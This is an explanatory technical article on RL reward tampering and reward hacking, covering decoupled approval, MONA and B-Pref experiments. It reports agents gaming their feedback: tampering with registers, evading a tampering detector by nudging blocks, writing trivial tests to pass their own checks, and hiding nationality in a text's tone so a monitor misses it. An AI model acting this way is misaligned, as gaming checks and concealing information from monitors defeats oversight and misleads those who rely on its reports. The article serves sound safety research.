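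Each algorithm ran 100 times on the two-action task from random starting values. With the correction, decoupled Q-learning favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs. Without the correction it did so in 15% of runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning never did. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded by the same measure in 95% of runs, and ordinary approval policy gradients in none. In the few failures, the agent started with such a strong preference for tampering that it did not explore enough to learn anything else.

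Decoupling without the correction can still help if the agent starts out unlikely to tamper. When Uesato and colleagues set the initial estimates to 0 for the desired action and −1 for tampering, the uncorrected version often settled on the desired action, while ordinary approval Q-learning went straight to tampering. They suggest this could be useful in real applications, where designers would try to make tampering unlikely from the outset.

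### The same advice with and without decoupling

A two-action task doesn't require a neural network, so the main experiment tested whether the argument also holds in Unlock Door, where an agent sees only images and has to discover by itself that the blocks move.

The Q-learning agents used the R2D2 design described earlier, and the policy-gradient agents used PPO with mostly the same network. Every approval-trained agent received ratings from the same approver. Uesato and colleagues also trained an agent on ordinary rewards that passed through the blocks, and compared all of these agents with the agent whose rewards arrived securely.

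| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL, rewards through blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL, secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10.0 at any point. This threshold keeps small errors in the physics simulation from counting, but it also makes the measure rather coarse. A shift of 8 points would not count, even though it could outweigh the approver's preferences between most movements, and a shift of 11 counts the same as one of 500. The percentages therefore measure how common large shifts were, not how much corruption the learner received in total.

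The figures are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, and the measurements come from 5,000 episodes with the trained policy held fixed. Sampling error is therefore small, about half a percentage point on a rate of 18%. The more serious uncertainty is whether another training run would have produced a different policy. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds and returns by less than 1, except for standard RL, whose tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds.

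The two policy-gradient rows give the cleanest comparison. Both agents trained myopically in the same room, on ratings from the same network, and differed only in whether the action they queried was the one they took. Tampering fell from 18% to 6%, a drop much larger than the variation between seeds. Better advice cannot explain the drop, because the synthetic approver rates an action equally well whether or not the agent takes it.

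Uesato and colleagues also say that decoupled agents earned higher returns than ordinary ones. That seems right for Q-learning, where the return rose from 9.5 to 11.9. For policy gradients, the gain from 13.4 to 13.7 is smaller than the variation they report between seeds, so those results are evidence that decoupling reduces tampering, but not that it helps agents collect more apples.

With Q-learning, decoupling alone lowered tampering by 7 percentage points, and the correction lowered it by another 7, to 12%. That is still twice the rate of the agent with secure rewards. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the correction works less well with a neural network, where changing the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for others. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, thinks the difference could be noise. The small reported variation between seeds makes noise less likely, but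 two runs are too few to rule it out.

The largest drop in the table, from 78% for standard RL to 26% for approval Q-learning, is harder to interpret. The approval agent was myopic and had an adviser that had already mastered the task with secure rewards. The standard agent had to learn from rewards it could corrupt, although it trained for 24 hours, compared with 8 for the approval agent. Comparing agents with the same approver can isolate the effect of decoupling, but this comparison changes both the planning horizon and the information in the feedback.

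The agents' behaviour suggests that myopia mattered. The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The approval agent collected apples until its route brought it next to a register, threw the register to get a high observed rating, and then went back to the task. It did not go out of its way to find a register, as one would expect of a myopic learner. The decoupled Q-learning agent usually ignored the registers even when it passed them. In Seek-Avoid, a second task with a different kind of approver, ordinary approval agents hardly tampered at all, so there was almost no tampering for decoupling to remove.

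### How much tampering is accidental

The decoupled policy-gradient agent's 6% might reflect a remaining incentive, or the agent might just bump into blocks on its way to the apples. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline, and the agent with secure rewards provides one. Moving a block could not change that agent's rewards, yet it also exceeded the threshold in 6% of episodes, so an agent indifferent to the registers apparently disturbs them about that often.

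An agent with a reason to be careful can mostly avoid such accidents. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering and used secure rewards to penalise the agent whenever the detector flagged possible tampering. The agent's tampering rate fell from 6% to 2%, and it still earned 14.4. Decoupled approval only removes the incentive to tamper. The approver in Unlock Door did not deduct anything for moving a block, so the agent had no reason to avoid moving one by accident.

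The detector failed when the rewards had to pass through the blocks. It caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that was not used in its training. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. A penalty leaves the original incentive in place, and the agent only needs to find one form of tampering that the detector misses. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with decoupling, so that any tampering the detector misses earns no reward.

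Decoupling also suits the way two-block registers corrupt feedback. Pushing a block mostly adds a constant to the approval ratings, which leaves the differences between them intact. This is close to what the theorem assumes, though Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab does not satisfy the assumption exactly. They also tested imitation agents, which learned by copying a demonstrator whose chosen action the register stored as a whole number. Adding a constant to that number turns it into the code for a different action. The imitation agents earned 14.0 with secure feedback, but when the numbers passed through the blocks, one imitation method earned roughly half as much and another about a quarter.

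Shah points out that each new episode in these experiments also resets the blocks. Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing a tampering action, but an agent can still try one by chance. That is probably enough if each attempt does little harm. But if one attempt could permanently rewrite the program that computes the feedback, not reinforcing it afterwards would not repair the program.

### A thousand random problems

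Because two training runs in one room are not much evidence for a general claim, Uesato and colleagues also tested the policy-gradient version on the 1,000 randomly generated problems mentioned earlier. They drew a random reward for every state and action pair, and chose the next state at random with probabilities that depended on the action. They also gave the states random amounts of corruption, scaled up to be larger than the rewards.

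The decoupled agent earned more than 80% of its approver's return in all 1,000 problems, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them. On average, the ordinary agent received higher observed approval but lower true approval than the decoupled agent, as one would expect if it had learned to steer towards states with large corruptions. It presumably succeeded when the best actions happened to lead to such states anyway, or when no action could reach them reliably.

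These problems fit the theorem much better than Unlock Door does, because the policy is a table with separate entries for each state and the corruption adds an amount that does not depend on the query. The 100% success rate is good evidence that the cancellation, which holds on average, also works in practice despite the noise in individual updates. We can infer little from it about rooms full of movable objects, for which Unlock Door is still the main evidence.

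As in Unlock Door, both agents in each problem had the same approver, so if it had learned its task badly, the standard would have been lower for both. A weak approver could make success easier or harder, but it could not by itself give decoupling an advantage.

### Later work

The Unlock Door experiments appear to have no published replication. Kumar and colleagues built REALab on one of DeepMind's internal simulators, so anyone outside the company would have had difficulty repeating the experiments exactly. The tabular experiments would be far easier to repeat, since they need only a few random distributions and a short program.

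Some later papers place the algorithms within broader theories without running them again. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats the mechanism that generates reward as a "delicate" part of the environment. In its framework, decoupled approval is a special case in which the agent's own policy, sampled a second time, serves as the baseline. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) connects decoupling to rating the individual steps of a system's work instead of the final result. It describes the decoupling algorithms as "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback" because they keep the feedback from depending directly on outcomes.

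MONA, the closest experimental successor, does not separate the query from the action. The ordinary approval agents in Unlock Door didn't either, and they still tampered when a single action was enough to do so. Heath reproduced and extended part of the work on MONA, but not the decoupling experiments.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested a way of producing approval that they consider conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in the data, so the model could score better by conveying it in the rewritten text anyway. To rate the rewriting step, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision and used the result as approval. The model being trained learned to hint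 at nationality through the tone of its rewritten text, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on those hints.

Replacing the agent's future self with a frozen model was therefore not enough, because the rating still depended on what happened after the action. The approver in Unlock Door avoids this problem by computing its rating from the agent's observation and the query, before anyone knows the action's outcome.

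Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, take a different approach to corrupted rewards. When a new experience arrives with an unexpected reward, their method simulates further training with and without it. The method then scores the two policies by the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. For example, an agent that already values watering tomatoes can reject an experience that would teach it to stand where every cell merely looks like a watered tomato.

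The method needs no approver, but it does need some initial experience free of reward hacking so that the agent's estimates start out favouring the intended task. Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience for their four gridworlds in versions of the tasks that offered no opportunity to cheat. In three simulated robot tasks, random movements were enough because they seldom triggered the faulty reward. Across ten seeds per task, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In the main experiments, the researchers also compared the method with an unprotected learner and a policy that stops learning after the initial training, but not with decoupled approval.

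## What the approver knows about the misbehaviour being tested

With ordinary approval training, agents tampered in 18% to 26% of episodes in Unlock Door but in only 1% in Seek-Avoid. Uesato and colleagues used the same learning algorithms in both rooms but different approvers, and the Seek-Avoid approver already penalised tampering.

The designer of a synthetic approver decides what its ratings take into account, and can build in the result the experiment is meant to test. If the ratings penalise the misbehaviour, an agent may behave well because of the ratings, regardless of which algorithm trained it.

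The two-action task from the decoupling study shows how this happens. The supervisor rates the desired action 1 and the tampering action 0, and tampering adds 10 to the rating the learner observes. Suppose the supervisor also subtracts a penalty from the tampering action's rating.

| Penalty | Observed rating of the desired action, ordinary training | Observed rating of tampering, ordinary training | Ordinary training favours | Decoupled training favours |
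|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Tampering | Desired action |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Tampering | Desired action |
| 20 | 1 | −10 | Desired action | Desired action |

Any penalty above 9 makes the two methods look equally good. An experimenter who used a penalty of 20 and trained only the decoupled agent might credit decoupling with a result that ordinary training would also have produced.

### Two approvers in two rooms

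Uesato and colleagues call an approver *tampering-agnostic* if its ratings contain no information about how feedback can become corrupted. The approver in Unlock Door is tampering-agnostic because its network learned from secure rewards, which the agent could not change by moving a block. It still gives lower ratings to an agent that plays with blocks while there are apples to collect, but only because this wastes time. Uesato and colleagues preferred such an approver for their main test because real supervisors will struggle to recognise every form of tampering.

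In Seek-Avoid, the agent has to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. For this task, the researchers used a *tampering-avoiding* approver, whose network they trained with a penalty for tampering. They could calculate the penalty because the simulator provided both the true and the observed reward.

| Agent in Seek-Avoid | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
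|---|---|---|
| Standard RL, rewards through blocks | 68% | 1.6 |
| Standard RL, secure rewards | 1% | 14.1 |
| Approval Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 1% | 13.7 |

The two policy-gradient agents tampered equally rarely, and their returns differed by less than the variation between training runs, so decoupling showed no benefit. With Q-learning, the decoupled agent earned 3.4 more than the ordinary one. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because ordinary approval Q-learning in Seek-Avoid was the only case where returns varied by more than 1 between runs.

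Uesato and colleagues attribute the low tampering rates to the approver. They report that tampering-agnostic approvers often tamper in Seek-Avoid, as do agents trained on their ratings. But they are unsure whether the penalty worked by removing myopic agents' incentive to tamper or just by making tampering harder to discover. In the second case, an agent that discovered tampering would keep doing it.

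The paper gives no figures for the tampering-agnostic approvers in Seek-Avoid and doesn't specify whether the agents that tampered often included decoupled ones. This matters because Seek-Avoid may be a poor test of decoupling with either approver. A network trained on secure rewards gains nothing by moving blocks, so if it moves them often, they are probably in the way of the objects it collects. A decoupled agent that learned to follow the network's ratings would then move them often too.

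Uesato and colleagues published results for the tampering-agnostic approver in Unlock Door and for the tampering-avoiding one in Seek-Avoid. Their explanation is plausible, but other differences between the rooms could also have contributed. Separating the effects would require training ordinary and decoupled agents with both kinds of approver in the same room.

### An approver derived from good behaviour

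MONA raises the same question, because its approver in the Camera Dropbox grid world comes from a policy that does not cheat. At each step, MONA trains the agent to choose

π(s) = argmax over a of [r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)]

where r^I is the immediate reward from the environment and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Farquhar and colleagues designed this method against *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return, none of which is enough on its own. In Camera Dropbox, the strategy is to block the camera and then put both boxes in the hole, which earns a reward of 2 instead of 1. The grid is usually 4×4, each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

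To build the approver, Farquhar and colleagues wrote a second reward function that gives +1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. They calculated the best policy for this reward by value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the episode, and used that policy's value function as the approval. The agent never received the second reward function, but the approval was calculated from it, and its −1 penalises exactly the behaviour that counts as cheating.

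Suppose, using invented distances, that an honest agent needs five moves to put one box in the hole, for a total of 0.95, while blocking the camera and putting in both boxes takes fifteen moves, for a total of 1.85. An agent that plans to the end of the episode will block the camera. A myopic agent compares only the next moves. A move towards the honest solution has a reward of −0.01 and leaves four moves to go, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. If the first move towards the camera leaves the honest policy six moves from finishing, it scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. The myopic agent therefore takes the honest route, because the approval for each move is calculated as if only one box will be put in afterwards.

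However, the approver does not remove every incentive to misbehave. If the camera is already blocked, one box is in the hole, and the other is one push away, a myopic agent would presumably push it in, because doing so earns an immediate reward of 1 and nothing in the value function is large enough to cancel that. This would be *single-step* reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge MONA cannot prevent. MONA works in Camera Dropbox because the myopic agent has no reason to set up that situation.

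### Noise and the optimisation horizon

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimises, from 1 to the full 50, and added random noise to the approval. Without noise, the agent that optimised only one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. The same policy supplied the approval throughout, so the policy's honesty alone cannot explain the good behaviour at short horizons.

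For longer horizons, the paper's general formula adds up the immediate rewards and includes approval once, at the end, but its description of the grid-world algorithm adds approval to the reward at every step. If the code added approval at every step, an agent with a long horizon could collect it repeatedly by blocking the camera to prolong the episode. This could have made cheating more attractive at long horizons, but it cannot be the only cause, because an agent that plans over the full episode still does best by putting in both boxes when there is no approval.

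Noisier approval made the myopic agent less likely to complete the task. In the example above, the approver rates the honest move only 0.02 higher than the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation as high as 0.9. If each rating receives independent noise of that size, the wrong move will have the higher rating about 49% of the time.

Agents with noisy approval did better when they could look further ahead, because they could then rely more on the actual rewards. Farquhar and colleagues found that even when the noise was large, they could choose a horizon at which the agent performed well without reward hacking. This is an encouraging result for imperfect approval, but they could find that horizon because they already knew what the reward hacking looked like. A designer who did not know would have trouble telling a horizon that improves performance from one that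 allows reward hacking.

The safe horizon also depends on how complicated the cheating is. In a modified game with four semi-translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it learned to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues note that in practice nobody will know this complexity in advance, so designers will need a conservative estimate.

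### Approvers that miss the cheating

Some of MONA's evidence comes from an approver that does not know the honest solution. In Test-driven Development, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, receives a programming problem, writes ten tests and then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct. The rating deliberately ignores *coverage*, or how much of the problem the tests check, so it does not penalise the model for writing ten easy tests.

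The code then gets a score based on the share of the agent's own tests that it passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses this score to train the test-writing step as well, whereas MONA trains each step only on its own score. Farquhar and colleagues used the same ratings and scores for both methods.

After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on tests the researchers had held back. Since the approver could not recognise the cheating, its advice cannot explain the difference. This makes Test-driven Development stronger evidence for myopic training than Camera Dropbox, where the approver had more help.

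Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini it was a "bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it much. They believe this prompt subtly affected what the model explored during training.

In Loan Applications, where the agent has to leave nationality out of its rewritten text, the approver does penalise part of the cheating. A monitor, another fixed copy of Gemini, lowers the rating for any reference to nationality. Nationality always gives the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) gives it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

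Ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while receiving almost no penalty from the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and left the correct answer unchanged. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through a more positive or negative tone, which the monitor did not detect.

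In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the monitor rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the text rather than mentioning it openly, which showed how little the penalty mattered. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. Good conduct can therefore come from the agent's earlier training as well as from the approver, and an experimenter could mistake either for an effect of the algorithm.

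### When accurate approval comes from outcomes

The monitor rates the rewritten text without knowing what decision will follow. When Farquhar and colleagues instead used the score of a frozen model's decision as approval, MONA agents learned to hint at nationality. The nationality swap confirmed that nationality influenced their decisions.

The scoring gives the agent an incentive to hint at nationality. If the frozen model makes the correct decision with probability q, the average score is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This exceeds 0.4, the most an agent can get without using nationality, when q is above 0.7. If the agent's hints let the frozen model decide correctly four times out of five, the agent will average 0.6.

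On average, this approval exactly predicts the frozen model's score, so a designer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. But the score rewards the use of nationality. The accuracy assumption is about the true return for the intended task, so approval can violate it while perfectly predicting the measured reward.

A theorem in the MONA paper leads to the same conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future return under the best policy for a given reward function, myopic training produces a policy that is optimal for that reward. They use this to show that myopic training need not reduce performance. But for the reward in Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy blocks the camera.

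Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | Main limitation or danger |
|---|---|
| Predicts what would happen if the overseer finished the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The action may look more useful than it is |
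| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may favour a hack that the overseer does not understand |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and observes the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and repeats the usual calculation | This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

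The prediction market rates an action before anyone sees the outcome. In Loan Applications, traders might notice the hint about nationality, correctly expect a high score, and bid up the rating. The overseer would then approve of the hint without understanding why the market rated it highly. A hack can therefore enter the ratings through a good enough forecast of the wrong reward, as well as through observed outcomes.

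The frozen decision-maker belongs in the same category as the overseers who finish the task and observe the reward. The Camera Dropbox approver also rates actions by how a fixed policy would continue, but that policy puts in only one box regardless of what the agent has done. The agent therefore cannot influence this policy to cheat, whereas it could influence the frozen model, whose decisions changed with the tone of the text.

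In a post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues also warn against ratings of individual steps that are "reverse-engineered from outcomes". The network that Uesato and colleagues used in Unlock Door comes close to this because it learned its values from the returns of past episodes. Its advice was good because those returns came from the correct reward, which the agent could not alter. If its training rewards had passed through the blocks, the same method would probably have produced an approver that recommended tampering.

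### Learned approvers in Camera Dropbox

An approver for a real task would usually have to learn from limited data. Heath turned the public Camera Dropbox code into a standard Python package and added approvers that learn this way. He first confirmed the original contrast from result files that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating the training. Those files contain runs with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that Uesato and colleagues also used.

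Heath's learned approver consists of two simple classifiers. One predicts the probability of intended behaviour and the other predicts the probability of reward hacking, both from the time step, the state and the action. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In some versions, Heath also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their outputs to match observed frequencies more closely.

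| Result in Camera Dropbox | Ordinary RL, released results | MONA with exact approval, released results | Heath's best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The best learned approver was a calibrated one, used to train an agent that optimised one step at a time. Nobody observed this agent hacking, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and presumably failed at the task in the rest. Its average return was −0.363, only slightly better than the −0.5 that an agent gets from the step penalty if it achieves nothing for all 50 steps.

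Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The experiments with learned approvers used 768 to 3,072 steps, and 1,536 steps is about 31 full-length episodes. Most configurations had only one training run. He acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything "has no opportunity to hack", and that longer training might lead to either competence or cheating.

The approver subtracts the predicted probability of hacking from every rating, so, like the approver in Seek-Avoid, it penalises the behaviour under test. This would make the absence of hacking hard to interpret even with longer training. The agent may not have hacked because myopic training removed the incentive, because the penalty discouraged hacking, or because the agent had learned too little to hack.

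Heath also built approvers with deliberate noise and misspecification, but he published no separate figures for them. His package lets users compare many kinds of approval in the same game, but his small experiments do not yet show which kinds are both safe and useful.

### Controls that can expose a leak

The most direct control is to train a baseline algorithm on the same approver. If the baseline behaves as well as the new method, the experiment gives no evidence that the new method was needed. Uesato and colleagues included this control in both rooms, and it showed that decoupling was unnecessary with the approver used in Seek-Avoid.

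The baseline also has to misbehave for the comparison to be informative. Farquhar and colleagues built another environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The ordinary agents tried various ways of coordinating but eventually settled on competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did. The researchers left the auctions out of their main results because there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

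The baseline also needs the same amount of training. Heath lists ordinary reinforcement learning among his configurations but reports its results only from the released runs of about a million steps. If an ordinary agent also fails to discover the camera trick in 1,536 steps, the zero for the learned approver is not evidence that the approver is safe.

An experimenter can also remove the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues did this in Camera Dropbox, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they avoided reward hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. Good approval was therefore important for competence, while myopia could discourage reward hacking without it.

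A different control starts training from a policy that already misbehaves. Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA, with noise-free approval, to a neural network that always blocked the camera. In all three trials, the network unlearned the cheating and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch took. So MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick. The same control could resolve the doubt about Seek-Avoid. If ordinary approval training with the tampering-avoiding approver stopped an agent that already tampered, the penalty must have removed the incentive to tamper. If the agent kept tampering, the penalty had probably just made tampering harder to find.

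Finally, it helps to check whether the baseline's misbehaviour is the kind the method is supposed to prevent. In Loan Applications, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' rewritten texts to a frozen model and measured how much lower its score was than the agents'. The gap was small for ordinary agents early in training, so their hints worked even on a reader that had not learned to decode them. It later grew to about half of the agents' score, as they learned to write hints that they could read better than the frozen model could. Only this later strategy depends on coordination between the two steps, which MONA is designed to prevent.

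## Approvers with errors added on purpose

Real supervisors make mistakes, so some researchers add errors of a known kind and size to a simulated supervisor's feedback and measure how much worse the agent does. The harm depends partly on how large the errors are, but more on whether they favour some actions over others.

### Noise, state bias and action bias

Suppose that an agent in state s asks about action k and receives the rating

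δ(s, k) + n + b(s) + e(s, k)

Here δ(s, k) is accurate approval. The term n is *noise*. The approver draws a new value of n for each rating, and these values average zero for every action. The term b(s) is a *state bias*, which shifts the ratings of all actions in a state by the same amount, as a supervisor in a bad mood might. The term e(s, k) is an *action bias*, which raises or lowers the rating of a particular action.

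A policy-gradient learner multiplies each rating by ∇log π(k | s), so its average update is

E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[e(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)]

Only the action bias remains. The noise drops out because it averages zero whichever action the agent asks about, and the state bias drops out for the same reason that centring the ratings is harmless.

Noise still increases the number of ratings needed. As in the decoupled two-action task, noise with a standard deviation of 5 means that the learner needs 200 ratings of each action to measure a true approval gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. (With N ratings of each, the standard error is √(25/N + 25/N).) If the approver also adds 1.1 to every rating of the worse action, that action's average settles 0.1 above the better action's. With normally distributed noise, the chance that the worse action has the higher average is as follows.

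| Ratings of each action | Standard error of the gap | Noise only | Noise and a bias of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 44% | 51% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 16% | 54% |
| 200 | 0.50 | 2% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | Practically 0% | 98% |

Collecting more ratings lowers the error rate of the learner with noisy feedback but raises that of the learner with biased feedback. After 200 ratings, the biased learner is wrong only slightly more than half the time, so an experimenter who stopped there could easily mistake the bias for a shortage of data.

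An action bias reverses a choice only if it exceeds the gap in approval between the actions. A bias of 1.1 would not change the choice at the door in the apple example, where the gap is 8, but it could reverse most choices between single movements, whose values may differ by a few tenths. Singh and Yee's bound describes how the losses from many such reversals can add up.

Noise can also become bias before it reaches the learner. Suppose the noise adds or subtracts 5 with equal probability, and the interface clips ratings to the range 0 to 1. The better action's rating of 1 becomes 6 or −4, and the worse action's rating of 0 becomes 5 or −5. The interface records both actions as 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both average 0.5 and collecting more ratings won't distinguish them.

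A similar problem arises if a program draws the noise once for each state and action and then stores it, because the agent gets the same wrong rating every time. With the figures above, the worse action would permanently have the higher rating in 44% of such choices. A trained network's errors also repeat, because the network gives the same value for the same inputs. Adding fresh noise to the Unlock Door approver's ratings would therefore not imitate the errors that its network already makes.

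### Which errors decoupling removes

In ordinary approval training, tampering produces an action bias, because the corruption changes the rating of the action that caused it. Decoupling turns this into a state bias, because the corruption now adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about.

Decoupling does not correct a supervisor's own bias toward an action, because the supervisor overrates that action in every query about it, whatever the agent is doing.

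The hardest case for decoupling is what Uesato and colleagues call a *self-aggrandizing action*, which raises the observed rating only for queries about itself. For example, an assistant might show its user a video that praises assistants for showing videos. Such an action violates the decoupling theorem's assumption that the corruption does not depend on the query.

In a small variation on the two-action task, the supervisor still rates the desired action 1 and the tampering action 0, but tampering now adds 10 only if the query is also about tampering. The agent tampers with probability p.

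| Training method | Average observed rating of the desired action | Average observed rating of the tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 | 10p |

Under decoupled training, a query about tampering collects the extra 10 only if the agent happens to tamper on the same step. An agent that tampers 5% of the time gives tampering an average rating of 0.5, so training makes tampering rarer. An agent that tampers 20% of the time gives it an average of 2, so training makes it more common, which raises its rating further. The average update to the log-odds of tampering is proportional to

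(10p − 1) p(1 − p)

and changes sign at p = 0.1. More generally, the tipping point is the approval gap divided by the size of the corruption. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, an agent that tampered more than once in a thousand steps would be past it.

An action that inflates another action's rating is less dangerous than one that inflates its own, because the second kind of error does not correct itself. With the first kind, the agent may prefer the overrated action for a while, but the tampering does not raise its own rating, so the agent should tamper less often and the inflated rating should fade.

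Better advice would not help either, because the supervisor in this example always gives the tampering action an accurate rating of 0. The outcome depends on how often the agent tampers at the start. An agent that starts by choosing at random between the two actions tampers half the time, which is far past the tipping point, while one that chooses at random among twenty actions tampers 5% of the time and is below it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can keep its guarantees with high probability if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. An experimenter could easily test this with a synthetic approver by programming the corruption and starting agents on both sides of the tipping point.

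### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Much research on deliberately faulty feedback uses comparisons between two behaviours instead of approval of single actions. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) noted that earlier experiments had simulated a teacher who always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They thought this unrealistic and built a benchmark with several kinds of imperfect teacher.

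Each teacher compares two clips of H steps, i and j. It first computes a weighted total of the true rewards in each clip,

R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t, summed over t = 1, …, H

and then prefers clip i with probability

P(i preferred to j) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ))

The number β controls how consistent the teacher is. When β is 0, the teacher chooses between the clips at random, and when β is infinite, it always picks the clip with the higher total. The factor γ controls how much the earlier part of a clip counts. Three other settings cover accidental mistakes, refusals to answer and ties.

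| Teacher | Setting that differs from the perfect teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses at random, favouring the better clip |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little |
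| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Declares a tie if the totals are close |

The thresholds for skipping and for ties rise as the agent improves, because Lee and colleagues set each to a tenth of the average total reward for a clip of that length under the current policy. If that average is 20, the Skip teacher skips any pair in which neither clip earns at least 2, and the Equal teacher calls a tie if the totals differ by less than 2.

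The Stoc teacher makes more errors when two clips have similar totals. With β = 1, it picks the better clip 99% of the time if that clip's total is 5 higher, 73% of the time if it is 1 higher and 52% of the time if it is 0.1 higher. The Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time regardless of the difference. As *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out, this produces labels that no reward function can explain. Under the choice formula, if clip A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A should beat C almost 99% of the time, but a Mistake teacher that ranks the clips in that order still prefers A to C only 90% of the time.

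The Myopic teacher's errors are closer to a bias, because it gives later steps more weight. In one 50-step clip, a robot might earn 1 per step for 40 steps, then fall over and earn nothing. In a second clip, it might lie on the floor for 40 steps, then earn 1 per step for the last ten. The true totals are 40 and 10, but with γ = 0.9 the weighted totals are about 3.4 and 6.5. The teacher therefore prefers the second clip every time, and repeating the query does not correct the error.

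Lee and colleagues measured the agents by *normalised return*:

(average true return after learning from comparisons) / (average true return after learning from the true reward)

A value of 0.8 means the agent earned 80% of what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. This division makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare and avoids blaming the teacher for a task that is hard even with perfect feedback. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers used success rates.

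B-Pref tested two algorithms that fit a reward model to the teacher's choices, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers and often badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the reward model on softened answers such as 95% to 5%, hardly helped against mistakes.

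The poor results with the Stoc teacher may be due to too few informative comparisons. The teacher's randomness matches the formula that the learner assumes, so the learner could recover the true reward with unlimited data. But the budgets in the walking tasks were at most 2,000 comparisons, and an untrained agent's clips probably earn similar rewards, which would make many of the early answers close to coin tosses.

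On the four-legged walking robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A plausible reason is that a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so the learner receives the same label for a tiny difference as for a huge one. A tie shows the learner that the difference is small. An approver that rates actions on a numerical scale already provides the size of the difference.

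### How later researchers used and changed the teachers

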